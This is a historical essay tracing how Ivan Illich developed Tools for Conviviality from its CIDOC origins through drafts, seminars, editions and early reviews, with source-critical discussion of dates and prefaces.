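# How Ivan Illich wrote Tools for Conviviality, 1971–1973

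## CIDOC and the step from schools to tools

In his short book *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), the social critic Ivan Illich argues that tools and institutions serve people well up to a certain size or power, but beyond that point they defeat their own purpose and people lose control of them. He proposes a political remedy, that a society should limit its tools so that people can keep using them for their own purposes.

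Illich (1926–2002) came to social criticism through the Catholic priesthood. He grew up in Vienna, where the Nazi authorities expelled him from school in 1941 because his mother had Jewish ancestry. According to *Ivan Illich*, a biographical article on the education site infed, he then studied in Florence and Rome, took a doctorate at Salzburg in 1951 and became a priest in Washington Heights, New York, in a parish of mostly Irish and Puerto Rican families. He next became vice rector of the Catholic University of Ponce in Puerto Rico. He lost that post in 1960 after opposing the local bishop, who had forbidden Catholics to vote for a governor who favoured state-sponsored birth control.

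### The centre in Cuernavaca

Illich developed the book at the Centro Intercultural de Documentación (CIDOC) in Cuernavaca, a resort town near Mexico City. Sources disagree about whether the centre began in 1961 or 1966. Hernando Calla's obituary *Ivan Illich* (2002) gives both years, and the education network Ecoversities (2022) gives 1966. The historian Saúl Espino Armendáriz settles the question in *Feminismo católico en México* (2019), drawing on letters and board minutes at Fordham University in New York.

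Illich's first venture was the Center for Intercultural Formation (CIF), which trained missionaries and Catholic volunteers bound for Latin America. Its founders incorporated it in New York in 1960, under Fordham's patronage, and opened it in Cuernavaca early in 1961. At the start of 1962 Illich proposed to its board a separate documentation centre, CIDOC, to look after the library and publications. Valentina Borremans, a Belgian who later co-wrote the first draft of the argument about tools, became CIDOC's director. In 1966, as relations between Illich and the American bishops broke down, the group reorganised itself around CIDOC and reduced CIF to an American office for handling donations. CIF survived on paper in New York until 1977, a year after CIDOC closed, so the infed article cannot be right that CIF simply changed its name to CIDOC.

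Illich's break with the Church changed who came to the centre. In January 1967 he published "The Seamy Side of Charity", an attack on American church aid to Latin America, in the Jesuit magazine *America*. Rome summoned him for questioning in 1968 and for a time barred clergy from attending CIDOC, and Illich gave up his ministry. According to Espino Armendáriz, the attempt to weaken the centre made it stronger, and students came from all over the world until 1976.

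Most students came to learn Spanish. Intensive courses with native speakers from Cuernavaca remained the main activity, as they had been at CIF. Each morning all students could attend a lecture known as "El Ciclo", and in the afternoons an institute within CIDOC offered many kinds of seminars. Illich liked to describe the place as "a free club for the search of surprise". Visitors who expected a countercultural paradise found timetables, a hierarchy and a dress code. Illich played down academic titles in front of reporters, although most of the teachers were researchers from well-known universities and several American colleges gave credit for the courses. In 1971 he resigned all his offices at CIDOC as a legal and financial precaution against the bishops, and stayed on only as a teacher.

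CIDOC printed much of what it collected and discussed. A library record shows that CIDOC (1970) began a second series of its *CIDOC fuentes* ("sources") with volumes on diocesan synods, so it was still publishing church history. Knox College's bibliography, *Books & Articles by Ivan Illich*, includes a volume of *Ciclo Lectures* that the centre issued in 1971. The title suggests that these were morning talks put into print. A text could therefore go from lecture to seminar to printed document within the centre.

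### *Deschooling Society*

Illich had already written one book in this way. In the introduction to *Deschooling Society*, Illich (1971) traces his interest in schools to Everett Reimer, whom he met in Puerto Rico in 1958. The two held regular discussions at CIDOC from 1967, and the chapters grew out of memoranda to Reimer. Illich presented them to participants in CIDOC's programmes on Wednesday mornings in the spring and summer of 1970. Dozens of participants offered suggestions or criticism, including the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire. Illich credits the American writer Paul Goodman with forcing the most radical revisions. Borremans kept pressing him to test the ideas against conditions in Latin America and Africa.

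Illich begins by arguing that schools train pupils to mistake a process for its result, such as teaching for learning or a diploma for competence. They then mistake medical treatment for health and police protection for safety, and ask for more of the same service whenever results disappoint. His chief example is Title One, a federal programme on which the United States spent over three billion dollars between 1965 and 1968 to help about six million disadvantaged children. He reports no significant gain in their learning. Illich partly accepts that the sum was too small and that officials spent it badly, since the money went into the general budgets of schools where only about half the pupils were the children it was meant for. But he thinks that schools, by their structure, resist any concentration of privilege on the poor, and that spending more money through them would also fail.

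He also argues from cost. Equal treatment for every American pupil through the end of high school would cost $80 billion a year, and the country was spending $36 billion. Latin American governments spent between 350 and 1,500 times as much on each graduate student as on the median citizen. Most of these countries legally required six to ten years of school, which branded as failures the majority who could not get them. Illich calls this condition "modernized poverty", in which people lack means, as the poor always have, and also lose confidence in what they can do without an institution.

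The figures are strong evidence that poor countries could not afford schooling on the North American pattern, but they do not rule out a cheaper kind of universal school. Against that, Illich has to rely on his claim that obligatory schooling disables people whatever it costs, for which the evidence is thinner. The infed article cites one critic, Gajardo, who complained that Illich's educational writings rest on intuition and hardly refer to research on learning. This is a little harsh given the many budgets in the chapter, though they concern spending and contain little about how anyone learns. In place of schools, Illich proposed four networks, which would give people access to educational objects, to others willing to demonstrate a skill, to partners for an inquiry and to independent teachers.

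The vocabulary of the next book comes from the fourth chapter, "Institutional Spectrum". Illich arranges institutions from right to left according to how they get people to use them. On the right are "manipulative" institutions, which conscript their clients or create a need in them. These include armies, prisons, mental hospitals and, close to the extreme, schools. On the left are "convivial" institutions, such as the telephone, the mails, public markets, sidewalks and drinking water, which people use without being persuaded. Small bakeries and hairdressers are left of centre. Car makers are well to the right because they create demand for the cars they make.

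Convivial institutions, such as parks and water supplies, need rules against abuses that would spoil them for other users, whereas manipulative institutions need rules that make people take part. People stop using a convivial institution once it has served their purpose, as when a caller hangs up after passing on a message, but in a manipulative one a failed course of treatment becomes a reason for a longer one. Carl Mitcham (2023) traces the title of Illich's book to this contrast in a philosophical essay from 1991, reprinted under the same title, *Tools for Conviviality*.

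Two passages of the chapter already point past schools. In one, Illich remarks that the agencies on the right, like the military, produce effects contrary to their aims as their operations grow. This is the later thesis in outline, but without an identifiable turning point. In the other, he discusses highways, which resemble a public network like the telephone but mainly serve the owners of cars, trucks and buses. He suggests that a poor country should build a web of simple trails and import a few models of sturdy vehicle with a built-in top speed of fifteen miles an hour. Here he proposes to limit a machine rather than sort institutions by how they recruit.

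### From schooling to industrial growth

In the introduction to *Tools for Conviviality*, Illich reports that by 1970 the research on education had found that compulsory schooling cannot give everyone an education. It had also found that other devices for producing and marketing mass education are technically more feasible than graded schools but ethically less tolerable, because they would condition workers and consumers more effectively and would appeal to managers and the public while destroying fundamental values. Its third finding was that a society that wants a high level of shared learning and critical exchange must set "pedagogical limits" on industrial growth.

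The last two findings are really judgements about what education is for. The summary's view of the replacements for school also differs in emphasis from what Illich wrote at the time. In November 1970, introducing *Deschooling Society*, he stressed that neither new classroom technology nor alternative institutions in the style of schools would deliver universal education. In the later summary he allows that such arrangements could succeed at fitting people to an industrial economy, and he worries that they will. This matters for the argument because replacements that work too well need a limit and can't simply be left to fail.

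Illich says that he cleared up some loose points of *Deschooling Society* in a *Saturday Review* article of April 19, 1971, but the date is almost certainly a slip. Knox College's bibliography lists only one piece from the magazine that year, "The Alternative to Schooling", in volume 54, number 25, dated June 19. June 19 was the twenty-fifth Saturday of the year, which matches the issue number, while April 19 was a Monday.

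Illich and his colleagues began to move beyond education when they stopped treating the school as a special case. In *Deschooling Society* he had called the school his "paradigm" and dealt with other bureaucracies only in passing, as when he noted that American medical spending on people over forty-five had doubled several times in forty years and had lengthened men's lives by 3 percent. The group now asked what schooling had in common with other industries, and concluded that each produces a service as a commodity, organises itself as a public utility and defines its product as a basic necessity.

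They looked next at medicine and transport. In medicine, compulsory insurance for professional care caught their attention, and the book's opening chapter uses medicine as its main example. They also observed that public transport tends to become compulsory once traffic passes a certain speed. Illich had noted in 1971 that a man without a car in Los Angeles may be almost immobilised. The later observation added a speed threshold to this complaint about cars.

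From these cases the group concluded that any service, once industrialised, has destructive side effects like the familiar ones from the overproduction of goods. If so, growth in services must have limits as inescapable as those on growth in manufacturing, and a well-formulated limit to industrial growth must cover both. A rich country could not escape the damage, as many people hoped, by making fewer cars and providing more schooling. Illich describes the belief that life will improve with more services instead of more goods as one of the errors people learn from institutions.

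Illich bases a claim about every service on only three kinds of institution, and in the introduction he asserts that services are like goods without demonstrating it. He seems aware of these weaknesses, since he calls the book a progress report, written up after a seminar in the summer of 1972, and hopes that someone will one day state a general theory of industrialisation precisely.

### Three terms

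Illich needed a common name for schools and engines to cover both in one theory, and he chose "tool". He applies it to drills, pots and syringes, to cars and power stations, to factories that make corn flakes or electric current, and to the systems that produce "education", "health" or "decisions". For him, a tool is any rationally designed device. Rules and codes count as much as hardware, because people shape a school curriculum or a marriage law for a purpose, just as they do a road network. He excludes only things, such as basic food or implements, that a given culture does not regard as open to rational design. Mitcham interprets the term as any explicitly articulated rational structure, material or cultural. Illich made the term deliberately broad so that a ceiling on the speed of vehicles and a ceiling on compulsory instruction could be parts of one proposal.

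Illich uses the phrase "industrial mode of production" from the first page of the introduction but never formally defines it. He consistently uses it for a system in which large institutions make standardised goods and services, including education as well as steel, for people whose role is to consume them. He holds that this mode of production was first fully rationalised in the manufacture of education, and he finds a blueprint for it in the proposal by the seventeenth-century bishop John Amos Comenius to teach everybody everything through successive grades.

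"Convivial" is the opposite term, and Illich kept it against the advice of friends because he wanted to continue a discussion that had begun with the Spanish form of the word. He knew that in English it suggested tipsy good cheer, so he applied it to tools rather than people to prevent confusion. A convivial society is a modern society that keeps its tools within responsible limits, so that technology serves "politically interrelated individuals rather than managers". A tool is convivial to the extent that anybody can easily use it, as often or as seldom as they like, for a purpose they choose. One person's use must not keep others from using it equally, and its use should be voluntary and require no certificate.

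None of this depends on how advanced the tool is. Illich's examples are a Mexican market, which runs on custom with very little planning; the mails, which need mostly organisation; and the telephone, which needs advanced engineering and which he had already placed on the left of his spectrum in 1971. Anyone with a coin can ring anyone they like, to do business or to quarrel, and no official can decide what they say to each other.

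## The drafts of 1971 and early 1972

Illich and Valentina Borremans wrote the first draft of the argument about tools in Spanish in 1971, as a working paper for a meeting at CIDOC the following January. About two dozen people came, whom Illich describes in the acknowledgments of the English edition as Chilean socialists and other Latin Americans. In the preface to *La convivencialidad*, the Spanish version of the book, Illich (1978) names Chile, Peru and Mexico as the main countries represented. He writes that the group discussed the hypothesis that some technical features of the means of production make it impossible to control them through a political process. A society therefore has political alternatives only if it accepts a common ceiling on certain technical dimensions of its means of production. Illich wrote this preface six years after the meeting, so the finished book may have influenced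 his wording.

The hypothesis was awkward for socialists, who expected a change of ownership to bring industry under political control. Salvador Allende's government in Chile, in office since November 1970, was nationalising copper mines and banks. If Illich and Borremans were right, nationalisation could change who received the output of a large industry but not what the industry did to people's lives. Illich used transport as an example in the next version. Fast vehicles, whether private cars or public buses, spread a city out until nobody can get around it on foot or by bicycle.

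In 1988 Illich gave a different account of the book's origin to the Canadian broadcaster David Cayley. *La Convivencialidad de Iván Illich* (Calla, 2012) translates passages from this interview in which Illich recalls being invited to the deliberations of the Club of Rome, an international group studying the limits to growth. He refused because its members worried only about material products and their effects on the environment, whereas he wanted to know what the tools of service industries do to a society. The two accounts are compatible. The socialists wanted to change who owned industry and the Club of Rome wanted to limit its physical output, but neither programme gave a reason to limit a public school system or a national health service.

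### The *Esprit* text

Illich reworked the paper for the Zeno Symposium, a meeting in Cyprus that the British philosopher Richard Wollheim organised. According to the French edition of the book, *La convivialité* (Illich, 1973), the Paris journal *Esprit* printed this version in March 1972. It appeared as "Inverser les institutions" ("Inverting institutions"), with criticisms by eleven writers. The paper probably circulated in other languages too, since *Bibliografía de Ivan Illich* (Masip Moriarty and Sánchez Uzábal, 2004) lists an "Institutional Inversion" that CIDOC issued in 1972 and an Italian "Capovolgere le istituzioni" from 1976, both with the same meaning as the French title.

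In *Az Illich-jelenség* ("The Illich phenomenon"), Farkas (1973) translated long extracts for *Korunk*, a Hungarian-language journal in Romania. In these extracts, Illich explains his main idea with the example of a prisoner. A prisoner may have more objects and services than his family outside, but he can't shape them to his taste or decide what to use them for. His punishment is the loss of what Illich calls conviviality. Illich defines conviviality as the opposite of productivity and uses the word to mean people's free and creative relations with one another and with their surroundings.

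Illich holds that every existing political system promotes productivity at the expense of conviviality, and does more to find customers for goods than to supply people with goods. One of his examples is a man who has an epileptic fit in the street. Politicians promise more doctors, and passers-by come to believe that only a doctor can help. At first they are afraid of the man, then they lose the ability to help him, and finally they stop caring because such cases are somebody else's job. Illich concludes that institutions produce the needs that keep them going.

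From this he draws the same conclusion the Chileans had heard in January. He argues that it distorts the question to suggest that pursuing productivity does less harm when a planning office directs it in the majority's interest. Better products and fairer shares would still leave people unable to make things for themselves. He therefore wants to reorient institutions so that they provide tools people can use to meet their own needs. He proposes a legal upper limit on what a society supplies, so that as many people as possible can get the tools they need for independent use.

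Medicine is the most developed case in the extracts. Illich compares American health insurance to a lottery in which the citizen must now play and the house always wins. Insurance pays for whatever treatment a doctor recommends, and costs per patient rise steeply as death approaches, so doctors and hospitals have a financial incentive to concentrate on the dying. He reports that American health spending was growing by 12 percent a year, faster than in any other sector, and that the cost of care in the first years and last two years of life was growing faster still. Boards of laymen with the power to hire and dismiss doctors could deal with dishonest doctors, but could not restrain an honest one who regards a patient's death after a serious operation as a professional failure. Illich thinks the public could control medicine only if it capped spending per person and allowed publicly paid doctors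 to choose from a fixed number of treatments.

This is more specific than anything in the working paper's hypothesis. It shows what a ceiling would mean for a service, which has no speed or horsepower to measure, and how severe the ceiling would be.

### Objections in *Esprit* and *Korunk*

Assogba (1978), in *« Deschooling Society » ou L'illichisme*, quotes several of the replies in *Esprit*. The economist Pierre Kende called Illich's proposal a collection of pious wishes without serious analysis behind it. His criticism is fair to the general part of the text, where Illich asserts that conviviality falls as productivity rises and supports this with the remark that people who care a lot about owning a car are less likely to pick up a hitchhiker. It is less fair to the pages on medicine, where Illich describes a mechanism that an economist could test.

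The ethnologist Michel Panoff admired the diagnosis. In his view, nobody had shown so clearly that governments of every kind were competing to raise productivity, or that a society that adopts a technology makes an irreversible political choice without consulting anyone. But he thought the remedy assumed that people really want freedom and friendship. In the extracts, Illich only asserts in reply that without conviviality life loses its meaning and people waste away.

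Jean-William Lapierre complained that Illich did not indicate what anyone could do to bring the change about, and that he criticised real movements, such as Ralph Nader's campaign for American consumers, without offering an alternative. Lapierre could not see which political forces would take up such a programme. Illich's text gives only a partial answer. He expected a critical point at which every attempt to improve the products of institutions, or to distribute them more fairly, had plainly failed, and people would be ready to set new aims, but he did not say who would carry out the change. Farkas made a similar complaint. He objected that Illich described conflicts between individuals and institutions but left out classes and ethnic groups, and compared him to a man who wants a seat at the peace talks without having a single division.

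Farkas mainly objects that Illich's criticisms don't fit poor countries. He says Illich attacks compulsory schooling while hundreds of millions of people cannot read, and claims that medicine causes more suffering than it relieves while hundreds of millions of children go without vaccination. Illich also complains that vehicles waste time, when many people cannot afford even shoes. Farkas grants that some of the theses may hold for America, but denies that whatever is bad for America must be bad everywhere.

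Illich argues that conviviality is the only wealth the poor still have, and that a Mexican worker can disinfect a wound more independently than a French medical student. A short list of permitted treatments would not rule out vaccination, and might free money for it. But the argument about thresholds concerns institutions that have grown too large, and in the extracts Illich hardly considers how a country below the threshold should reach an adequate level.

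Farkas also quotes a French doctor who conceded that people would cost less to treat if they gave up smoking, but asked whether doctors should meanwhile refuse to care for patients with lung cancer. Illich argues that cancer surgery sometimes postpones an easier death and leads to a much worse one. That is a reason to let patients decline an operation, but it does not justify a limit that would deny treatment to those who want it. The doctor has the stronger argument on this point.

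### The Ottawa text

Illich took what he calls the third version to the Canadian Conference on the Law, which met in Ottawa in January 1972. The meeting at CIDOC took place the same month, and *Esprit* printed the second version two months later. He must therefore have been adapting the argument for lawyers at about the time the Latin Americans were discussing the first draft, and he had moved on to the third version before readers saw the *Esprit* debate.

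The jurists and legislators in Ottawa met to discuss the direction of Canadian legislation over the next ten years. Illich attended with his friend Greer Taylor, who died before the book came out. In the French preface, Illich writes that the book took shape there, and he attributes the importance of the common law in the second part of the argument jointly to the conference and Taylor's collaboration. In the Spanish preface, he is more definite about the date and recalls that he first used the common law as a model before this audience. He would have liked to use the *fueros*, the traditional charters of Spain, to make the same points to Spanish readers, but he had discovered them too late.

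Taylor's contribution is hard to measure. The English acknowledgments name him and Borremans as the strongest influences on Illich's ideas, ahead of four other people, including the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm. Those who commented on the Ottawa text included the Norwegian criminologist Nils Christie, the Portuguese scholar Boaventura de Sousa Santos, and José Antonio Viera-Gallo, a Chilean who served in Allende's ministry of justice. Illich expected a Toronto publisher to release their comments in mid-1973.

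The *Canadian Bar Review* lists Illich as the author of a commentary from March of that year, *The Law and the Legal Profession in the Twenty-First Century*. It recommends that lawyers anticipate future problems and help regulate the rate of change, which is close to the conference's theme. But the journal's abstract attributes the piece to an editor, so the commentary is uncertain evidence of what Illich said in Ottawa.

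Illich had proposed in the *Esprit* text that the law should set a limit, but in the extracts he does not explain how people without a party or a planning office could bring such a limit about. The common law, which grows out of particular disputes, offered one possible way.

### The "Overgrowth" talk

A recorded talk shows the argument at an intermediate stage. New Scare City's *Overgrowth* (2013), a transcript on a blog about Illich and his circle, dates the talk to 1971 or 1972 and places it in New York. Illich says he is 45, so he was speaking between September 4, 1971, and his next birthday. He also says he does not know whether the Supreme Court has decided a case about the schooling of Amish children, "because it must have happened in the last week". The Court heard the case, *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, on December 8, 1971, and decided it on May 15, 1972.

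The remark fits the middle of May 1972 best, though Illich may have confused the hearing with the decision. The later date also fits his memory of Ottawa, because he already argues from the common law in the talk. If he gave the talk in December, he had used the model at least once before he met the Canadians.

Early in the talk, Illich addresses the difficulty Panoff raised, though he may not have read Panoff by then. He says it is no use describing a convivial society as more desirable, since "nobody will impose on himself the sacrifices needed" to live in it. He proposes instead to identify the dimensions in which the growth of tools already threatens society, and to look for principles that most people still accept and that would justify scaling the tools down. This makes the case for limits depend much less on a love of freedom and friendship. He names six dimensions, which he calls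 an arbitrary choice for discussion, and the book's third chapter also has six headings.

| Term in the talk | Illich's meaning in the talk | Heading in the book | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution | Production uses up and poisons nature until the biosphere may suddenly fail | Biological Degradation | New name |
| Monopoly | One kind of product leaves people unable to meet a need by themselves | Radical Monopoly | Fuller name, already in use in the talk |
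| Addiction | People need more and more instruction to live among complex tools | Overprogramming | New name, already in use in the talk |
| Polarization | New models appear so fast that the age of people's goods decides their rank | Polarization | Same name, but the point about new models moves to Obsolescence |
| Lawlessness | Change makes precedents useless as a basis for judgment | Obsolescence | No longer a separate heading |
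| Dysfunctionality | Tools defeat their own purpose, as when faster transport takes up more time | Frustration | New name |

Most of the changes are only in the labels, which Illich had not yet fixed. Within the same hour he calls the third dimension addiction, drugging, over-programming and "hooking". The fourth and fifth dimensions changed more. In the talk he treats the flow of new models as a cause of inequality and the loss of precedent as a separate problem for the law. In the book, as Calla summarises it, both belong to obsolescence, and polarization is the gap between an increasingly poor and powerless majority and the professional elites who make decisions for it. The new arrangement is better because rapid change causes both the inequality and the loss of precedent.

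For each dimension, Illich considers the usual remedies and finds them inadequate. He argues that pollution controls make products more expensive, so fewer people can afford them, and that American companies clean up at home by moving poisonous factories to Latin America. He also applies limits to the South. If every country received an equal allowance of pollution and depletion per person over a hundred years, he argues, Chile would already have to cut back. This challenged the hope that Chile could industrialise its way out of poverty.

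On monopoly, Illich tells a story that also appears in the *Esprit* text. He had a bad cold and wanted an antihistamine. A pharmacist sold him a bottle marked with his name, the dose and a number, but would not tell him what was in it without the doctor's permission. In the talk this happened on a visit to New York, and in *Esprit* on a lecture trip to Iowa. The story illustrates radical monopoly either way, but the discrepancy is a reason to be careful with his anecdotes.

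He also states his position on ownership more fully than in the hypothesis of 1971. He supports public ownership of the means of production and thinks the public may need it, beyond a certain scale, to control what industry makes. But he argues that without control of the product, public ownership makes a radical monopoly "much more effective". In his view, Nader's safer and cheaper cars would only let more Americans spend more time travelling, and Swedish consumer cooperatives do not protect people who would rather not consume, and usually leave out services.

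Illich finds some hope against over-programming in the American courts. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a company could not require a high-school diploma for a job unless the diploma was related to the work. He warns that companies might hire sociologists to prove such a connection. He also recalls a girl of 16 or 17 from the Midwest who tested and treated 119 schoolmates for syphilis. She ended up in court, where doctors testified that no public health district had re-examined all its patients after treatment, as she had. The judge dismissed the case on a technicality. These examples partly answer Lapierre because they show individuals using the law against an institution.

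The evidence for dysfunctionality was still thin. Illich and some friends were comparing several societies at intervals of five or ten years. They had found no country where vehicles went much faster than 20 miles an hour without making the median person spend more hours travelling and work harder to pay for it. He gives no figures, but the claim is more exact than his suggestion in *Deschooling Society* that poor countries should import slow vehicles, because he now names a speed at which the benefit turns into a loss.

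### The word "convivial"

Illich explains his main term in the talk by comparing three languages. He mentions the tipsy English sense only in passing. The French word came from Jean Anthelme Brillat-Savarin, author of *The Physiology of Taste* (1825), whom Illich calls the greatest of cooks who ever wrote. In Spanish he connects it with *convivencia*, "living together", which he describes as very rich and full. In the introduction to the English edition, Illich suggests that the word had worked well in French because Brillat-Savarin had given it a specialised meaning that nobody could confuse with the new one. Farkas had no such word in Hungarian, so he settled on a compound meaning "being together" and told his readers that "people's qualitative living together" would have been no worse.

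In the *Esprit* text, conviviality is still a quality of relations between people. In the book, Illich applied "convivial" to tools and needed another word for the people who use them. He chose "austere", though he knew it had acquired bitter connotations. He took the term from Thomas Aquinas, for whom austerity excludes only pleasures that distract from or destroy personal relations, and is part of a larger virtue of friendship or joyfulness.

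## From seminar text to published book, summer 1972 to 1973

In the summer of 1972 Illich presented his argument about tools to a seminar at CIDOC. In November 1970 he had ended the introduction to *Deschooling Society* by inviting critical contributions to seminar sessions on "Alternatives in Education", which he expected to hold in 1972 and 1973. The summer seminar may have been one of these with a wider agenda, or a separate meeting.

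### The summer seminar

In the acknowledgments of the English edition, Illich calls the participants' papers "very helpful" and thanks 23 participants by name. The group was more mixed than the Latin American socialists who had come in January. It included Everett Reimer, who had earlier worked with Illich on schools; Joseph Fitzpatrick, a Jesuit sociologist at Fordham who studied Puerto Rican migrants; Hartmut von Hentig, a German school reformer; and Francisco Miró Quesada, a Peruvian philosopher and former minister of education. Also in the group were Michael Maccoby, a psychoanalyst who had studied a Mexican village with Erich Fromm; William Ophuls, an American political scientist interested in ecological scarcity; and Francisco Varela, a Chilean biologist in his twenties.

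The "John MacKnight" on the list is almost certainly John McKnight of Chicago. *Bibliografia sobre... Ivan Illich*, a reading list from the Biblioteca de Ciències Socials, a university library in Barcelona, includes an article on national health insurance that Illich published in June 1973 with McKnight and the physician Robert Mendelsohn. So at least one participant went on working with Illich on medicine.

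Illich tells the participants that they will recognise their ideas in the book, "and often their words", but he does not say who wrote about what or mark any of the borrowings. Mitcham counts more than fifty names in the acknowledgments and calls the book to some extent a cooperative text. He counts only two footnotes, so a reader cannot separate Illich's sentences from those of his guests.

CIDOC published the seminar papers itself. In the preface to the Spanish edition, Illich writes that Isaac Rogel, who ran the centre's documentation service, gathered the contributions into several volumes, and he gives a post office box in Cuernavaca for anyone who wants copies. One of these volumes is probably *Retooling society III* (Illich, 1973), number 80 in CIDOC's series of *Cuadernos* ("notebooks"). The library record lists it as an English volume with various pagings and a bibliography on pages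 37/4 to 37/42, which would suit a collection of separate papers with 39 pages of references in the thirty-seventh. A Central American union catalogue also lists a CIDOC volume titled simply *Retooling society* (Illich, 1973), classed as Spanish despite its English title.

CIDOC could publish such volumes while a discussion was still going on. According to *Illich rebelde*, on a Mexican website devoted to Illich, the centre printed and bound a *Cuaderno* in its own workshop in two or three weeks, whereas a commercial publisher needed months.

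Dennis Sullivan helped Illich edit the final English version, "patiently and critically" in Illich's words. After the manuscript had gone to the publisher, the Indian educationist J. P. Naik and his friends made more suggestions. Illich incorporated what he could while correcting the proofs, probably a phrase here and there, but he does not identify the changes.

### Three prefaces

Illich introduced the English, French and Spanish editions separately, and he gives three accounts of how the book took shape. In the English introduction, he writes that the book "in its present form" came out of conversations at CIDOC in the summer of 1972. In the French preface, he writes that it took shape around the Ottawa meeting in January 1972 and that Harper & Row accepted the English text at the end of the summer. He adds that he used the same text for a series of seminars at CIDOC and in India. In the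 Spanish preface, he credits his CIDOC seminars from 1971 to 1973 and writes that the book reached its definitive form after he spoke to the Canadians.

These accounts are mostly compatible. The book had its outline after Ottawa, and the summer seminar then supplied ideas and wording. The dates in the Spanish preface cover the whole process, from the first draft with Borremans to the French revision. The Indian seminars mentioned in the French preface would also explain how Naik read the text before it was in print.

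If Harper & Row accepted the text at the end of the summer, Illich had very little time to rewrite it in light of that summer's conversations. Most likely, the publisher accepted a working draft, and Illich and Sullivan finished the manuscript afterwards. In the French preface, Illich calls the text the publisher accepted a "working document". The book's Library of Congress number begins with 72, the year the library assigned it, so the title was already on Harper & Row's list before the end of 1972.

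Illich's thanks to the seminars cannot show how much any one of them contributed to the book, because he reused the same courtesy for different groups. In the English version, he writes that the participants of summer 1972 will recognise their ideas and words. In the French, he says this of the members of the seminars at CIDOC and in India, and in the Spanish, of everyone who took part from 1971 to 1973. The English account is the most useful on this point because he wrote it closest to the events and named people.

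Illich revised the book in the summer of 1972, again in proof, and once more for the French edition in the spring of 1973. The Spanish preface's statement that the book reached its definitive form soon after Ottawa therefore can't be right as it stands.

The Spanish preface is also older than its usual date of January 1978. That date comes from a Mexican edition of 1985, in which Illich signs the preface at Ocotepec, a village near Cuernavaca. Nearly the same preface appears in the edition that the Barcelona publisher Carlos Barral first issued in March 1974. There Illich signs from CIDOC, which closed in 1976, and writes that he is handing the translation to Barral. He must therefore have described the meeting of January 1972 within about two years of it, so his account of the hypothesis discussed there deserves more trust than a recollection from 1978 would. When he redated the preface,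 he removed the mentions of Rogel and the translator and described Borremans as co-founder and director of CIDOC.

### Harper & Row and the magazines

Harper & Row published *Tools for Conviviality* on April 18, 1973, according to the trade magazine Kirkus Reviews (1973). Fitzhenry & Whiteside published it in Canada at the same time, and a British edition from Calder and Boyars was on sale by October for £2.25.

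The American edition was volume 47 of World Perspectives, a series that the philosopher Ruth Nanda Anshen planned and edited. *Deschooling Society* had appeared in the same series. The series had a board of eleven, which included the physicists Werner Heisenberg and I. I. Rabi, the zoologist Konrad Lorenz, the theologian Karl Rahner and Illich himself. Because Illich was on the board, the book's inclusion in the series does not show that outsiders had tested its argument.

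Anshen opened the volume with a ten-page statement of the series' aims, in which she expects a new consciousness to lift humanity out of its "spiritual and moral captivity". She warns that the statement is not a preface to any particular book, and it would have suited this one poorly. As Mitcham points out, Illich wrote that his subject was "tools and not intentions", and he wanted to examine how tools are built, regardless of their users' character.

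Illich explains in the introduction that the essay had grown too long for an article and too intricate for instalments, but magazines still printed parts of it. The copyright page credits the March/April 1973 issue of *Social Policy*, and the list from the Biblioteca de Ciències Socials gives the piece's title as "Two Watersheds: The American Public Health System", which shares the first chapter's title. *Saturday Review: Education* printed the six-page "Convivial Tools" in April, and *American Poetry Review* printed a selection under the book's title in May and June.

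The Manila journal *Philippine Studies* also published *Re-Tooling Society* (Illich, 1973) in its first issue of that year. The catalogue entry has no summary, so only the title connects the article with the book. But the title resembles that of the CIDOC booklets, and in the book Illich calls for "a retooling of society". *Re-Tooling Society* was probably a working title that he dropped for the English edition.

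### The first reviews

*Kirkus* published a hostile review on April 1, before the book was on sale. The anonymous reviewer called the book a "broad rehash" of Illich's earlier writings, said it was often muddily written, and described it as a plan for a "neoprimitive" economy in which people would travel at bicycle speed, die at home and work with hand tools. The reviewer placed Illich in a tradition of reactionary anti-capitalist thought and cited the *Times Literary Supplement* for the view that his outlook was compatible with fascism. The reviewer conceded little except that Illich did not write like a demagogue.

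The reviewer was right that Illich wanted drastic cuts in goods and services for everyone, which admirers of his remarks on craftsmanship could easily overlook. But the reviewer was wrong about hand tools, because Illich counted the telephone as convivial and said it was a mistake to think that a convivial society would have to exclude every large tool and all centralised production. The reviewer also claimed that Illich admitted choosing "conviviality" because people would resist "austerity", but Illich uses both words in the introduction, "conviviality" for tools and "austerity" for people.

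Kenneth Minogue, a political theorist at the London School of Economics, gave the British edition a more considered reading in *Philosophy, and fashion*, published in *The Spectator* on October 6 (Minogue, 1973). He admired Illich's gift for striking phrases and did not doubt his moral passion, which he compared to that of Socrates and Rousseau. He traced the argument to the early Marx, William Morris and, on doctors, George Bernard Shaw. He also credited Illich with trying to change people's minds, rather than announcing, as more pretentious radicals did, laws of history that would bring the revolution anyway.

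Minogue criticised the reasoning. He thought Illich described his vision vaguely and took a few selected features of modern society, such as grading in schools and specialisation in medicine, for its essence. He was puzzled to find General Giap's North Vietnamese troops among the examples of conviviality. He also objected that Illich could not quite take seriously anyone who disagreed, because Illich assumed industry had "conditioned" them.

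This last objection is strong. In the introduction Illich writes that industrial expectations have so narrowed people's vision that any alternative to mass production sounds to them like a return to past oppression or a design for noble savages. That describes the *Kirkus* reviewer fairly well, but it would apply equally to a critic with good reasons, so Illich could not use it to tell the two apart. On the selection of evidence, he could have pointed to the bibliographies and working notes that, according to his French preface, were available in CIDOC's library and document series. But these were of little use to a reader in London, and the book itself had only two footnotes.

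The reviewers disagreed about his politics. *Kirkus* saw him as a reactionary whose rhetoric had attracted radicals, while Minogue, himself a conservative, found his usual arguments "very close to the present radical mainstream". *50 Years Ago*, a socialist comment reprinted on the World Socialism website, complains that Illich "seems to have a ready press" and quotes from a long BBC Radio 3 interview in which he was still defending his 1971 hypothesis about oversized tools.

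### The French version

By the spring of 1973 Illich had to provide a French text for Éditions du Seuil. He writes in the preface that he was not ready for a new book but refused to publish a mere copy of the American one. Vincent Bardet prepared a translation, and Illich reworked all of it with critical help from Luce Giard, a historian of science. A French library's record of the 157-page *La convivialité* lists Giard and Bardet only as translators, but the title page more accurately describes the French version as made "in collaboration with" them.

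Some of the changes are corrections. In the English first chapter, Illich quotes the Medical College of Shanghai, which confessed in 1968 to training doctors who ignored "five million peasants". The French version has five hundred million, which fits a country that then had more than 700 million people, most of them in the countryside. The French also gives 1971 as the date of the college's report that a million health workers had reached an acceptable standard, where the English has only "today".

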